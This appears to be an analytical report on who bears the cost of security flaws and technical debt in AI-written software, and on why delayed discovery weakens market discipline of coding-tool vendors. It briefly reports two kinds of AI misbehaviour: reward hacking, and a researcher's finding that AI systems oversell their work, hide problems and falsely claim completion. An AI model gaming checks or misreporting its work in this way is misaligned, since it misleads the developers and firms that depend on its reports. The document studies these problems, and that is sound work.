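# Who pays for defects in AI-written software, and when: delayed harm and market discipline

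## What would it mean for the market to discipline AI coding tools?

AI coding tools are programs that write software from instructions in ordinary language. GitHub Copilot, which launched in June 2021, suggested lines of code as a programmer typed. Later tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take a request, write the files, run the tests and correct errors until the tests pass. A buyer who tries one learns within minutes whether the resulting software starts and does the job, and how long the work took. But a security flaw can go unnoticed in working software for years, and badly organised code may look fine until somebody has to change it.

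Market discipline is the pressure that lost sales, lower prices and a damaged reputation put on a seller to keep quality up. When a program crashes on its first run, it is easy to see how that pressure would reach the tool vendor, the company that sells the coding tool. It is much harder to see how it would do so for a latent defect, a fault that passes tests and review at delivery and appears only later.

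### The case for trusting the market

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made the optimistic argument in an interview at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which "are not looking to have models that are unsafe," and that no customer asks for more invented facts or harmful outputs. Because companies are risk averse and dislike unpredictable technology, until recently she saw safety and sales as fully aligned.

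Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn (2025) much the same in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*: "Businesses value trust and reliability." A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure than its competitors. But the Amodeis are not neutral, and the sales record is hard to interpret because Kahn also reports that Claude was winning customers largely by outperforming rivals at tasks such as coding, which would probably have brought Anthropic business on its own.

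Writers with no product to sell reach a similar view. The post *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* makes the general point that companies that ignore what customers want usually lose out to companies that supply it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main way AI is kept under human control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense." Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, with a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of the difference in commercial success, though regulators with the power to revoke a licence also contributed.

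Coding looks like an especially good case for market discipline. Griffith, in *Why Software Development Fell to AI First*, describes feedback in software as "immediate, objective, and unambiguous" because a programmer can run the code and know within seconds whether it works. In a post that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave two reasons for AI's fast progress in this kind of technical work. Tests either pass or fail, which gives training a clear target, and business customers value the results highly, so AI companies assign most of their people to improving them. Vendors seem to want to eliminate even reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check on a task without doing the task. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* acknowledges that AI companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds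 of it, since it makes their models less usable, but warns that they might settle for quick fixes.

In its strongest form, the argument is that the buyers are mostly businesses with money at stake and staff who can judge the product. They see bad code fail and can switch to a rival's tool the same week, which gives the vendor that lost them a strong reason to find out why. No regulator needs to define good behaviour in advance, because thousands of paying customers are already testing for it. A comment on *Want to win the AGI race?* describes a broader version, in which governments, the media and industry standards reinforce consumer demand and make it nearly impossible to release a powerful but badly behaved model. That version may well be right, but it relies on law and politics, and it leaves open how much buyers could achieve by themselves.

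### What the argument depends on

For a defect in the code to cost the tool vendor a sale, five things have to be true:

1. The buyer notices the defect.
2. The buyer notices it in time to act, while the tool that caused it is still on sale and the harm is still small.
3. The buyer traces it to the tool, and not to a colleague's edit, a vague instruction or some other piece of software. (This tracing is called attribution.)
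4. The buyer bears enough of the cost to care.
5. The buyer can switch to a better tool.

All five hold reasonably well for code that crashes. A writer for Scientific American built several websites with Claude Code by describing each problem and having the tool fix it. Someone working that way notices visible faults within minutes, loses their own time to them, and has little else to blame, since the tool wrote all the code. Switching is also easier than in most business software. Kahn reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some Office features to Claude after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations, and that the design company Figma chose Claude for its app-building product while keeping OpenAI and Google models for other features. At the end of 2025, most large companies were willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, which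 suggests that buyers pay for quality when they can see it.

If training and customers both reward code that passes tests, neither puts pressure on AI developers to improve qualities the tests don't cover. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He found this mostly on harder and larger tasks, on tasks outside straightforward software engineering, and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is one researcher's experience, and it is somewhat encouraging that ordinary coding comes out comparatively well. But we would also expect this pattern if AI developers fix what they and their customers can measure and leave the rest.

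Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same limit in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, contrasting transport with social media, where market forces arguably failed to align revenue with the public good. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds do, so the companies face no comparable penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Coding tools plausibly resemble transport when a defect makes software crash, and social media when the defect is a hidden security flaw.

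### A booking site and the parties around it

An invented example will serve from here on. A firm of six people sells guided walking holidays. Its office manager, who has never worked as a programmer, subscribes to a coding assistant at $20 a month and builds a booking site over a few weekends. She means it as a trial. It works, customers like it, and the firm keeps it. (Willison warned in March 2025 that a good enough prototype often faces pressure to go into production.)

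The site's one fault is that it never checks whether a booking belongs to the logged-in customer viewing it. Each booking has a page whose address ends in the booking number, such as 1041. The manager tests the page only with her own bookings, so every test passes. Thirty months later, a stranger changes 1041 to 1042, sees another customer's details, and writes a short script to collect the other customers' names, home addresses, phone numbers, and the dates when each household will be away.

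That missing line of code involves a chain of six parties. The last column of the table lists what each would lose if no law or contract shifted the cost.

| Party | Role | In the example | Loss from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | The company whose model runs inside the assistant | Almost nothing |
| Tool vendor | Sells the coding tool | The seller of the $20 assistant | At most, one subscription |
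| Developer | Uses the tool to write software | The office manager | Her time, perhaps her job |
| Deploying firm | Runs or sells the software | The walking-holiday firm | Repairs, apologies, lost bookings |
| End user | Uses the software, or has data in it | The firm's customers | Privacy, fraud, perhaps a burglary |
| Public | Has no dealings with the software | Banks and police | Refunds and investigations |

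One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also sells Claude Code, while Anysphere sells the coding tool Cursor, which Kahn describes as relying heavily on Claude. In many firms the developer is an employee, but a person building alone may be both the developer and the deploying firm. In every case, the end user has no contract with the tool vendor. A customer whose address leaks has no subscription to the coding assistant to cancel, and most likely doesn't know that one was used.

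Most of the conditions that held for a crash don't hold here. Nobody notices anything for thirty months. By then the firm has paid about $600 in subscriptions, and the vendor has probably replaced the model several times, so a firm that cancelled in anger would be rejecting a different product from the one that wrote the page. The manager may not know whether the assistant left out the check or she removed it in a later edit. The firm bears part of the loss, and its customers bear much of the rest. The firm can switch tools in an afternoon, but the old code stays in place. Whether the vendor owes the firm anything depends first on the vendor's terms, which a later section covers.

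### Late discovery and misplaced cost

Two things went wrong in the example, and either can happen without the other. The firm learned of the defect too late, and much of the harm fell on people who had no say in choosing the tool.

Suppose the manager had built a private stock ledger with a rounding error that cost the firm, and only the firm, a few thousand pounds over three years. As the buyer, the firm would have every reason to care about the error, but it would find out late. Now suppose that the booking site had been unusable from its first day for blind customers with screen-reading software. Anyone could have found that out in ten minutes, but the firm might still have done nothing, because most of the harm fell on the people it shut out. Better testing would help with the ledger, but it would do little for the blind customers unless somebody also gave the firm a reason to act on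 the results.

The security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore described both problems for software in general, in passages that TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces. They wrote that systems are especially prone to fail when the person guarding them "does not suffer the full cost of failure." They also wrote that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code.

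Economists described the information problem decades before AI coding tools existed. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying from those that only use reveals, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. Economists now call products of the second kind experience goods. The buyer may get a bad product once, but the seller then loses the next sale. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after normal use. A patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Darby and Karni noted that the distinction between experience and credence qualities is less clear when use reveals the quality only after a long time.

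The booking site falls on that blurred line between experience and credence qualities. The firm can tell whether the pages load by using them, but whether they keep strangers out is a credence quality for thirty months, until the firm suddenly finds out. By then it has renewed its subscription about thirty times, and none of those renewals reflected the flaw.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. In its example of second-hand cars, quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see x, so all cars must sell at one price, p, and only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. For any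 price up to 2, the average quality on offer is then p/2. A buyer can expect a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, and will not pay p for it. Lowering the price drives out the better cars that remain, so the expected value is still only three-quarters of the price. In this example nothing sells at any price, although every sale would have left both sides better off.

The market for coding tools has not collapsed, and Akerlof's model fits only part of it. Buyers can compare speed, price and the share of tests passed, and vendors compete hard on all of these. The model applies to qualities that buyers cannot compare. If one vendor spends heavily to make its tool add access checks and another does not, and customers cannot tell the two tools apart, the careful vendor cannot charge more. In Akerlof's terms, the return on good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers, whose average quality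 it raises, and only slightly to the seller who paid for it. An important difference from used cars is that the owner of a bad car knows it is bad, whereas a tool vendor may not know how many latent defects its product leaves behind, and may have little commercial reason to find out.

Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names, which let a disappointed buyer retaliate. A brand works this way only if the buyer notices the poor quality and blames the right brand. The report later uses a formal model to examine how much delay alone weakens this remedy.

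Economists call the problem of misplaced cost an externality, meaning a cost (or benefit) that a transaction puts on someone outside it. The vendor and the walking-holiday firm agreed a price of $20 a month, which did not include the risk to the firm's customers. Even if both sides had known about the missing check from the start, the price might still have left out most of that risk.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) brought these ideas to software security. It argued that insecurity owed at least as much to perverse incentives as to inadequate technical measures, the common explanation. One example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible, and British banks grew careless. Banks in both countries could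 see the disputes coming in, so the difference came from who paid for the fraud, not from slow discovery. The paper helped start the field of information security economics, whose first workshop followed in June 2002, as Anderson recalls in *Security Economics*.

Daniela Amodei described a modern case of the same kind in her interview with McDowell before a Stanford audience. She said the tension between safety and revenue is now about time, citing a new class of Anthropic model that the company held back from general release because of its potential for cyber warfare. Much of the danger was to people running software that nobody had patched yet. Customers wanted the model anyway, and she said telling them to wait was uncomfortable. By her account, Anthropic held the model back out of a sense of mission, against the wishes of its paying customers. Her brother had said in a podcast interview,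 reported by Fortune (2026) in February, that Anthropic is under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes that pressure harder to bear.

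## How long do security flaws in AI-written code stay hidden?

The thirty months that the walking-holiday firm took to learn that its booking site leaked is an invented figure, but a realistic one. In the older, mostly human-written software that researchers have measured, half of the security flaws lasted about three years or longer. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI-written code, because most of it is too new. AI has also become very good at finding flaws, so the old figures may be going out of date.

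### Five stages of delay

The life of a security flaw has up to five stages, which Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, set out roughly as follows:

1. A developer or a coding tool introduces the flaw.
2. Somebody finds it.
3. Somebody discloses it to the public, often as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.
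4. The people who look after the software release a fix.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the fix.

Flaws are sometimes disclosed before they are fixed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined 312 CVEs and found that this happened in 7.55% of cases. Companies sometimes fix flaws in their own products without ever disclosing them.

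Harm can begin at any point after the flawed code goes live, because the person who finds the flaw may be an attacker. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an older study of data from 11 million computers, which found 18 flaws under attack before anyone had disclosed them. Those attacks had run for 312 days on average, and the longest for 30 months. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold. Other attackers can learn about a flaw from the same disclosure that helps defenders repair it.

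Researchers usually measure vulnerability lifetime, the time between the code change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it. For market discipline, what matters is feedback latency, the time between writing defective code and the moment its buyer learns of the defect. The two are close when a friendly researcher finds the flaw and reports it. When an attacker finds it first and keeps quiet, the buyer may learn nothing until the damage shows. (EU reporting deadlines, which a later section covers, apply to part of this gap.)

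### The record before AI coding tools

It is much harder to date a security flaw's arrival than its fix. Programmers save their work as a series of dated changes, called commits, and often label the ones that repair a known flaw, so fixes are usually easy to date. To estimate when flaws arrived, Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox and Chromium browsers, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They linked each CVE to the commits that fixed it, then looked up which earlier commits had last changed the lines the fix removed and the lines around those it added. They averaged the dates of those earlier commits, giving more weight to commits that accounted for more of the lines.

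The study tested this method on 1,171 CVEs for which the commit that introduced the flaw was already known. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days, and the method overestimated it by 117 days. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, so the study relies on averages over at least 20 flaws.

The flaws had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, or about four years. The mean was about two years for Chromium, seven for OpenSSL and nearly nine for tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Within a project, the type of flaw made no significant difference to its lifetime.

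The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, the same shape as radioactive decay. With a mean of four years, the share of flaws that somebody has found and fixed t years after their introduction is

1 − e^(−t/4)

After one year, 78% of the flaws are still in the code (e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78) and 22% are gone. Half are gone after about 2.8 years (4 × ln 2). The measured lifetimes are similar, with 20% of the flaws fixed within 376 days and 50% within 1,081 days. The table gives the same calculation for a two-year mean, like Chromium's, and a seven-year mean, like OpenSSL's.

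| Time since the flaw entered the code | Gone, 2-year mean | Gone, 4-year mean | Gone, 7-year mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| 1 year | 39% | 22% | 13% |
| 30 months | 71% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 years | 86% | 63% | 44% |
| 10 years | 99% | 92% | 76% |

On the four-year curve, the booking site's thirty months is slightly quicker than average. A flaw has only a 12% chance of surfacing within six months, and by then the tool vendor may well have replaced the model that wrote it. Some flaws will surface only after the legal time limit for a claim, which a later section covers. The curve also implies that a flaw that has stayed hidden for three years has the same 22% chance of surfacing in the next year as a new flaw.

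These figures probably understate the delay, because they count only flaws that had been found and fixed when the researchers collected their data. The flaws still hidden then will tend to be the slowest to surface. The projects are also unusually well inspected, since the study required each to have at least 100 recorded CVEs. The average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year also rose by about 43 days a year.

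Newer measurements give shorter times for some kinds of software. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an average of 511 days in open-source projects written in JavaScript, a language common on websites. If those lifetimes are also exponential, half of the flaws would be gone within a year. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) compared collections of reusable open-source packages and found averages from 847 to 1,473 days. A booking site is probably more like these projects than like the Linux kernel, so four years may be too long an estimate for it.

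*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, January 2026) measured how long 125,183 faults in the Linux kernel stayed hidden, using the label kernel developers add to a fix to identify the commit that caused the fault. The mean was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7. Only 158 of these faults had a CVE, so the sample is mostly ordinary bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a mean of 4.7 years for security flaws in the same kernel. The two methods differ, but we would expect security flaws to stay hidden longer because, unlike many ordinary bugs, they usually cause users no trouble until an attacker exploits them.

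### Tracing flaws to AI-written code

The best public count of flaws from AI coding tools comes from the Vibe Security Radar, which a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology started in May 2025. (Vibe coding means letting an AI tool write software without reading the result closely.) Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, described the method in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The team takes newly published flaws from public databases and finds the commit that fixed each one. It then traces the flaw back to the commit that introduced it and looks for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag naming the tool or a bot's email address. AI agents with access to the project's full history then investigate whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

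The team covers about 50 tools. It found that AI-written code had caused 6 of the CVEs disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, bringing the total to 74. The latest count on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, up to 24 March 2026, is 78, of which 43 are rated high or critical. Several resemble the booking site's missing check. In one, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, decided whom to trust by a display name that any sender could change, instead of a fixed identifier. In another, a video program called MyTube let strangers make themselves administrators.

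Zhao thinks the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. He extrapolates mostly from OpenClaw, a project that has more than 300 published security advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding. Its developers removed most of the AI signatures, and the team can confirm only about 20 cases. The estimate is rough, but the confirmed count is surely too low. Some tools, including GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, leave no signature. Claude Code leads the count largely because, as Zhao put it, it "always leaves a signature." The method also requires a known fix, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the team had scanned came with one.

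Zhao told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count of 78 is a lower bound, and that the team has not shown the remaining cases to be human-written. AI tools may therefore cause a larger share of flaws than 78 out of 46,831, which is under 0.2%. The rise from 6 to 35 is also hard to interpret, because the count would have risen even if the quality of the code had stayed the same or improved. AI tools were writing a fast-growing share of public code (Zhao put Claude Code alone at over 4% of GitHub commits in a single month), and the code already written was getting older.

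*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that commits by AI agents come before human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The paper attributes this to developers mostly giving agents repair and maintenance work. The finding is no evidence that AI commits cause extra bugs, but it also doesn't show that agents write safer code than people given the same job.

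### Why young code looks better than it is

A flaw that takes four years to surface cannot have surfaced yet in code that is ten months old. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation ends before the slower flaws surface.

Suppose that AI tools write code at a steady rate for one year, and that its flaws surface on the four-year curve. At the end of the year, the oldest code has been exposed for twelve months and the newest for a day. About 12% of the flaws would have surfaced by then, leaving nearly eight hidden for every one known. If the tools' monthly output grew during the year, as it did in 2025 and 2026, the known share would be smaller. These hidden flaws are in addition to the ones Zhao's multiplier covers, which people have disclosed but can't trace to an AI tool.

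The real ratio could be better or worse than eight to one. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories while it was still a young project, so flaws in software that attracts attention can surface much faster than the curve predicts. Flaws in a site that no researcher has heard of may take much longer to surface.

Right-censoring also distorts averages. Claude Code has been available only since early 2025, so nearly every flaw that the Georgia Tech team has traced to it surfaced within about a year of being written. An average over those flaws would make them look short-lived compared with the four-year baseline, even if AI-written and human-written flaws surfaced at the same speed. Slow flaws have had the most time to surface in AI code from Copilot's first years, but that code consists mostly of the inline suggestions that leave no trace. The next section covers a study that followed issues in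 AI-written code over time.

Qu's kernel data probably overstate how much faster bugs are being found. Qu reports that the share found within a year rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, and considers this real progress. The zero is probably an artefact, since kernel developers did not use the label regularly until several years after 2010 and so could not have labelled a quick fix that year. A better comparison is between 2018, at 54%, and 2022. But the percentages cover only the bugs found so far, and more of the slow bugs from 2022 are still missing. If bugs from both years had surfaced on the same two-year curve, the reported share would still have risen from about 40% to 48%. The actual rise was about twice as large, so some of the improvement is probably real.

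### Is AI bug-finding shortening the delay?

All of these lifetimes come from a period when people searched for flaws with the help of fairly simple tools. An AI model that can write an access check can also detect a missing one, and it can read code far faster than a person. If AI models find flaws soon after other AI models write them, the four-year baseline would no longer apply, and delayed feedback would be much less of a concern. This seems to me the best argument that the problem will shrink by itself.

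The catalogue of known flaws has grown. The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 47,801 new CVEs in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. November 2026 had 17,223, nearly six times as many as November 2025. At mid-year, forecasters expected about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), but the total passed that in September. Much of the growth came after 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own and belongs to the class that Anthropic held back from general release.

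On the most favourable reading, all of the increase comes from people and AI models finding existing flaws faster. If fixes kept pace, finding flaws six times as fast would cut their mean lifetime from four years to about eight months, and more than three-quarters would surface within a year.

That reading is too generous, though I can't tell by how much. Some of the new entries come from software that nobody had examined before, and some are flaws in newly written code, including AI-written code. Reporting habits also change the totals. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of routine fixes. Epoch AI's dates are publication dates, so they don't show when a flaw was written or found. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to use open records to reconstruct the histories of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, but had to leave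 out the date of introduction because the records don't contain it.

Fuzzing also sets a discouraging precedent. Around 2016, open-source projects began to use modern fuzzing widely, in which a program feeds software strange inputs until something breaks. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to first raise the average lifetime of fixed flaws by exposing very old ones, and then lower it by catching new ones early. They found neither effect in the Linux kernel's memory errors, the natural target of fuzzing. New fuzzing techniques kept exposing old flaws in parts of the kernel already fuzzed. However, one fuzzer had led to more than 3,000 kernel fixes, most of which never received a CVE and so could not affect the result. AI models can also read code and reason about its purpose, which fuzzers can't do, so the precedent may not hold.

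If AI does clear a backlog of old flaws, the average lifetime of fixed flaws will rise before it falls. Qu saw a similar effect on a small scale, where bugs fixed in 2025 had an average lifetime of 2.8 years, against 2.1 for the full history, because the 2025 fixes included many very old bugs. A rising average over the next year or two could therefore be good news.

### Found but not fixed

Finding a flaw does not protect anybody until somebody repairs it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched alongside Mythos Preview, gives selected companies and open-source groups access to the model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the open-source work at 2 November 2026:

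| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The maintainers who look after open-source projects had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. There are often few of them, and they receive thousands of reports that an AI model produced very quickly. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and that a released fix may not be widely installed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

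VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher assessment. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws. That count had risen by just 15 since September, while nearly 12,000 new findings arrived. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. An earlier check by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found that Claude rated 91.5% of a sample of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

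Both counts come from Anthropic: 629 is its headline total, and 217 is the number in its ledger of individual findings. Garrity had already found a mismatch in the earlier check, when the headline total was 421 and the ledger count was 202. Over about two months, the headline total rose by 208 and the ledger count by 15, so I suspect Anthropic is slow to update individual entries. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of both sets of figures, also concluded that only part of VulnCheck's criticism holds up.

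Right-censoring also affects the count of fixes. About 2,600 findings had reached a maintainer by Garrity's earlier check, so around half of the November reports were probably little more than two months old. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found that projects took a median of 34 days to fix a CVE, and that a CVE had a 20% chance of still being open after 150 days. Fixing one in eight is slow by that standard, even allowing for the recent reports, but the share fixed will probably grow.

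This still reduces feedback latency, because a maintainer who receives a valid report learns of the flaw that day, whether or not a fix follows soon. The people who run the software don't benefit until the fix is released and they install it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier research finding that about 41% of flaws in Python packages were fixed only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. Installation can take far longer, and faster discovery does little to shorten that delay. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) puts the average delay before an open-source project releases a patch at 30 days, but it cites an audit of 1,067 commercial codebases as evidence that flaws may persist for about five years in products that reuse the code.

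### Are attackers getting there sooner?

So far, attackers have not kept pace with the rising number of disclosures. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months and down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI help, so AI-found flaws seem about as likely to be exploited as others.

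The percentage fell because the number of CVEs rose by 45%, but the number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10% over the previous six months. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so some of the 2026 flaws that look harmless now will be exploited later. If AI bug-finding were already closing holes before attackers could reach them, we would hope to see the number of exploited flaws fall, but it had not fallen by the middle of 2026.

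The time from disclosure to attack seems to be getting shorter, though perhaps not only because attackers are faster. Garrity's median for exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall may come from the growing number of new CVEs, since more of the exploited flaws will then be new even if no attacker has sped up. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day their CVE appeared fell from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in the two previous years, which suggests that attackers were not much quicker overall.

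The dates are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that most recorded exploitation dates are just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. More than 1,000 fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch, so those attacks had begun earlier, often by years. Where exploitation followed disclosure in their data, the median gap was 298 days, nearly four times Garrity's figure. Only 15.7% of the exploited flaws had any dated evidence of a fix. In the 59 clear cases where the fix came after the recorded exploitation, the median delay was 7.6 days. I would not put much weight on any single figure here, but it seems safe to say that a firm that takes months to install a fix is exposed for long enough to matter.

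### Does private business code benefit?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from famous open-source projects. Linux, OpenSSL, Wireshark and PostgreSQL are among the 11 projects behind the four-year baseline, and they also appear in Anthropic's list of AI-found CVEs. Anyone can read their code, and researchers gain a reputation by finding flaws in it. The booking site has neither advantage. It will probably never have a CVE, because the CVE catalogue is meant to warn users of shared software, and only one firm runs this site.

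Large companies can find and fix many flaws without outside readers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, several times the number in the public ledger. KIberblick points out that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. In an earlier update on the project, Anthropic said that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

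One advantage of private code over open source is that its owner can both pay for a search for flaws and order the repairs. According to Techzine, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic offered to large businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks of public testing. Open-source maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them after about seven months. The flaws in the two counts may differ greatly in seriousness, and the first count comes from the company selling the product. Still, a business with money and security staff can plausibly cut its feedback latency from years to weeks.

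The walking-holiday firm has no security staff, and the first person to test its site for flaws may be an attacker, who could find the flaw without reading the code, just by changing 1041 to 1042 in the address bar. Attackers do target small firms' websites. Garrity found that content management systems, the ready-made programs behind many websites, made up a third of the flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, mostly because of add-ons for WordPress.

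The manager's own coding assistant might well find the missing check if she asked it to look for ways that one customer could see another's booking. This would take a few minutes and add almost nothing to the cost of her subscription. But she would only think to ask if she already suspected that kind of flaw, and then she would probably have tested the page with a second customer's account. The vendor could run such a review by default, but this would make the tool slower and more expensive to run, and she would see no benefit for the next thirty months.

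## When do maintenance problems appear, and can an employer trace them to the tool?

The walking-holiday firm can lose money on its booking site even if nobody attacks it. Suppose the manager wants to offer group discounts in the second year. If the coding assistant put the price calculation in one place, the assistant can make the change in ten minutes. If it wrote slightly different versions for the booking page, the confirmation email and the refund form, the job takes a weekend, and the refund form may keep using the old prices until a customer complains. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that save time now and make later changes slower or riskier.

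Technical debt, unlike a security breach, can't be traced to a particular day. The firm loses a few hours at a time to slower changes and repeated repairs, and those hours add up. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm that put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software.

Technical debt, like the rounding error in the stock ledger but unlike the leak, mainly costs the deploying firm, which is the tool vendor's customer. End users also lose a little when improvements come late. If delay were the only obstacle to market discipline, the market should handle technical debt best.

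### How much of the debt stays in the code?

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of the question, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They searched public GitHub projects for commits with the same kind of AI signature that the Georgia Tech team looks for, and kept only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code from projects that at least 100 users had starred. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories, written with Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer.

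For each commit, the study ran static analysis on the affected files just before and just after the change. Static analysis checks code, without running it, for patterns that tend to cause trouble. The study counted a warning against the AI commit only if it was new and pointed to a line that the commit had changed.

They found 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that work but make code harder to understand or change. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, mostly references to variables that did not exist, and 4.7% were security issues. All of the issues came from about 9% of the commits, which added an average of 17.5 each.

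Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of its project. They could track 464,900 issues, of which 105,364 (22.7%) remained.

| Time since the AI commit | Issues followed | Still present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

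The share of issues that remain is about the same in the oldest group as in the newest. If issues disappeared at a steady rate, the oldest group would have the smallest share. Perhaps developers clear most issues within weeks and leave the rest. The table can't confirm this, because it doesn't follow the same code as it ages, and the four groups differ in their months, mixes of projects and versions of the tools.

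Individual cases vary just as widely. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote an error handler that hid failures, and a developer fixed it within hours. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin used an undefined variable, which crashed the program whenever that line ran, and the fix took 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit for another project, and it was still there when the researchers looked in 2026.

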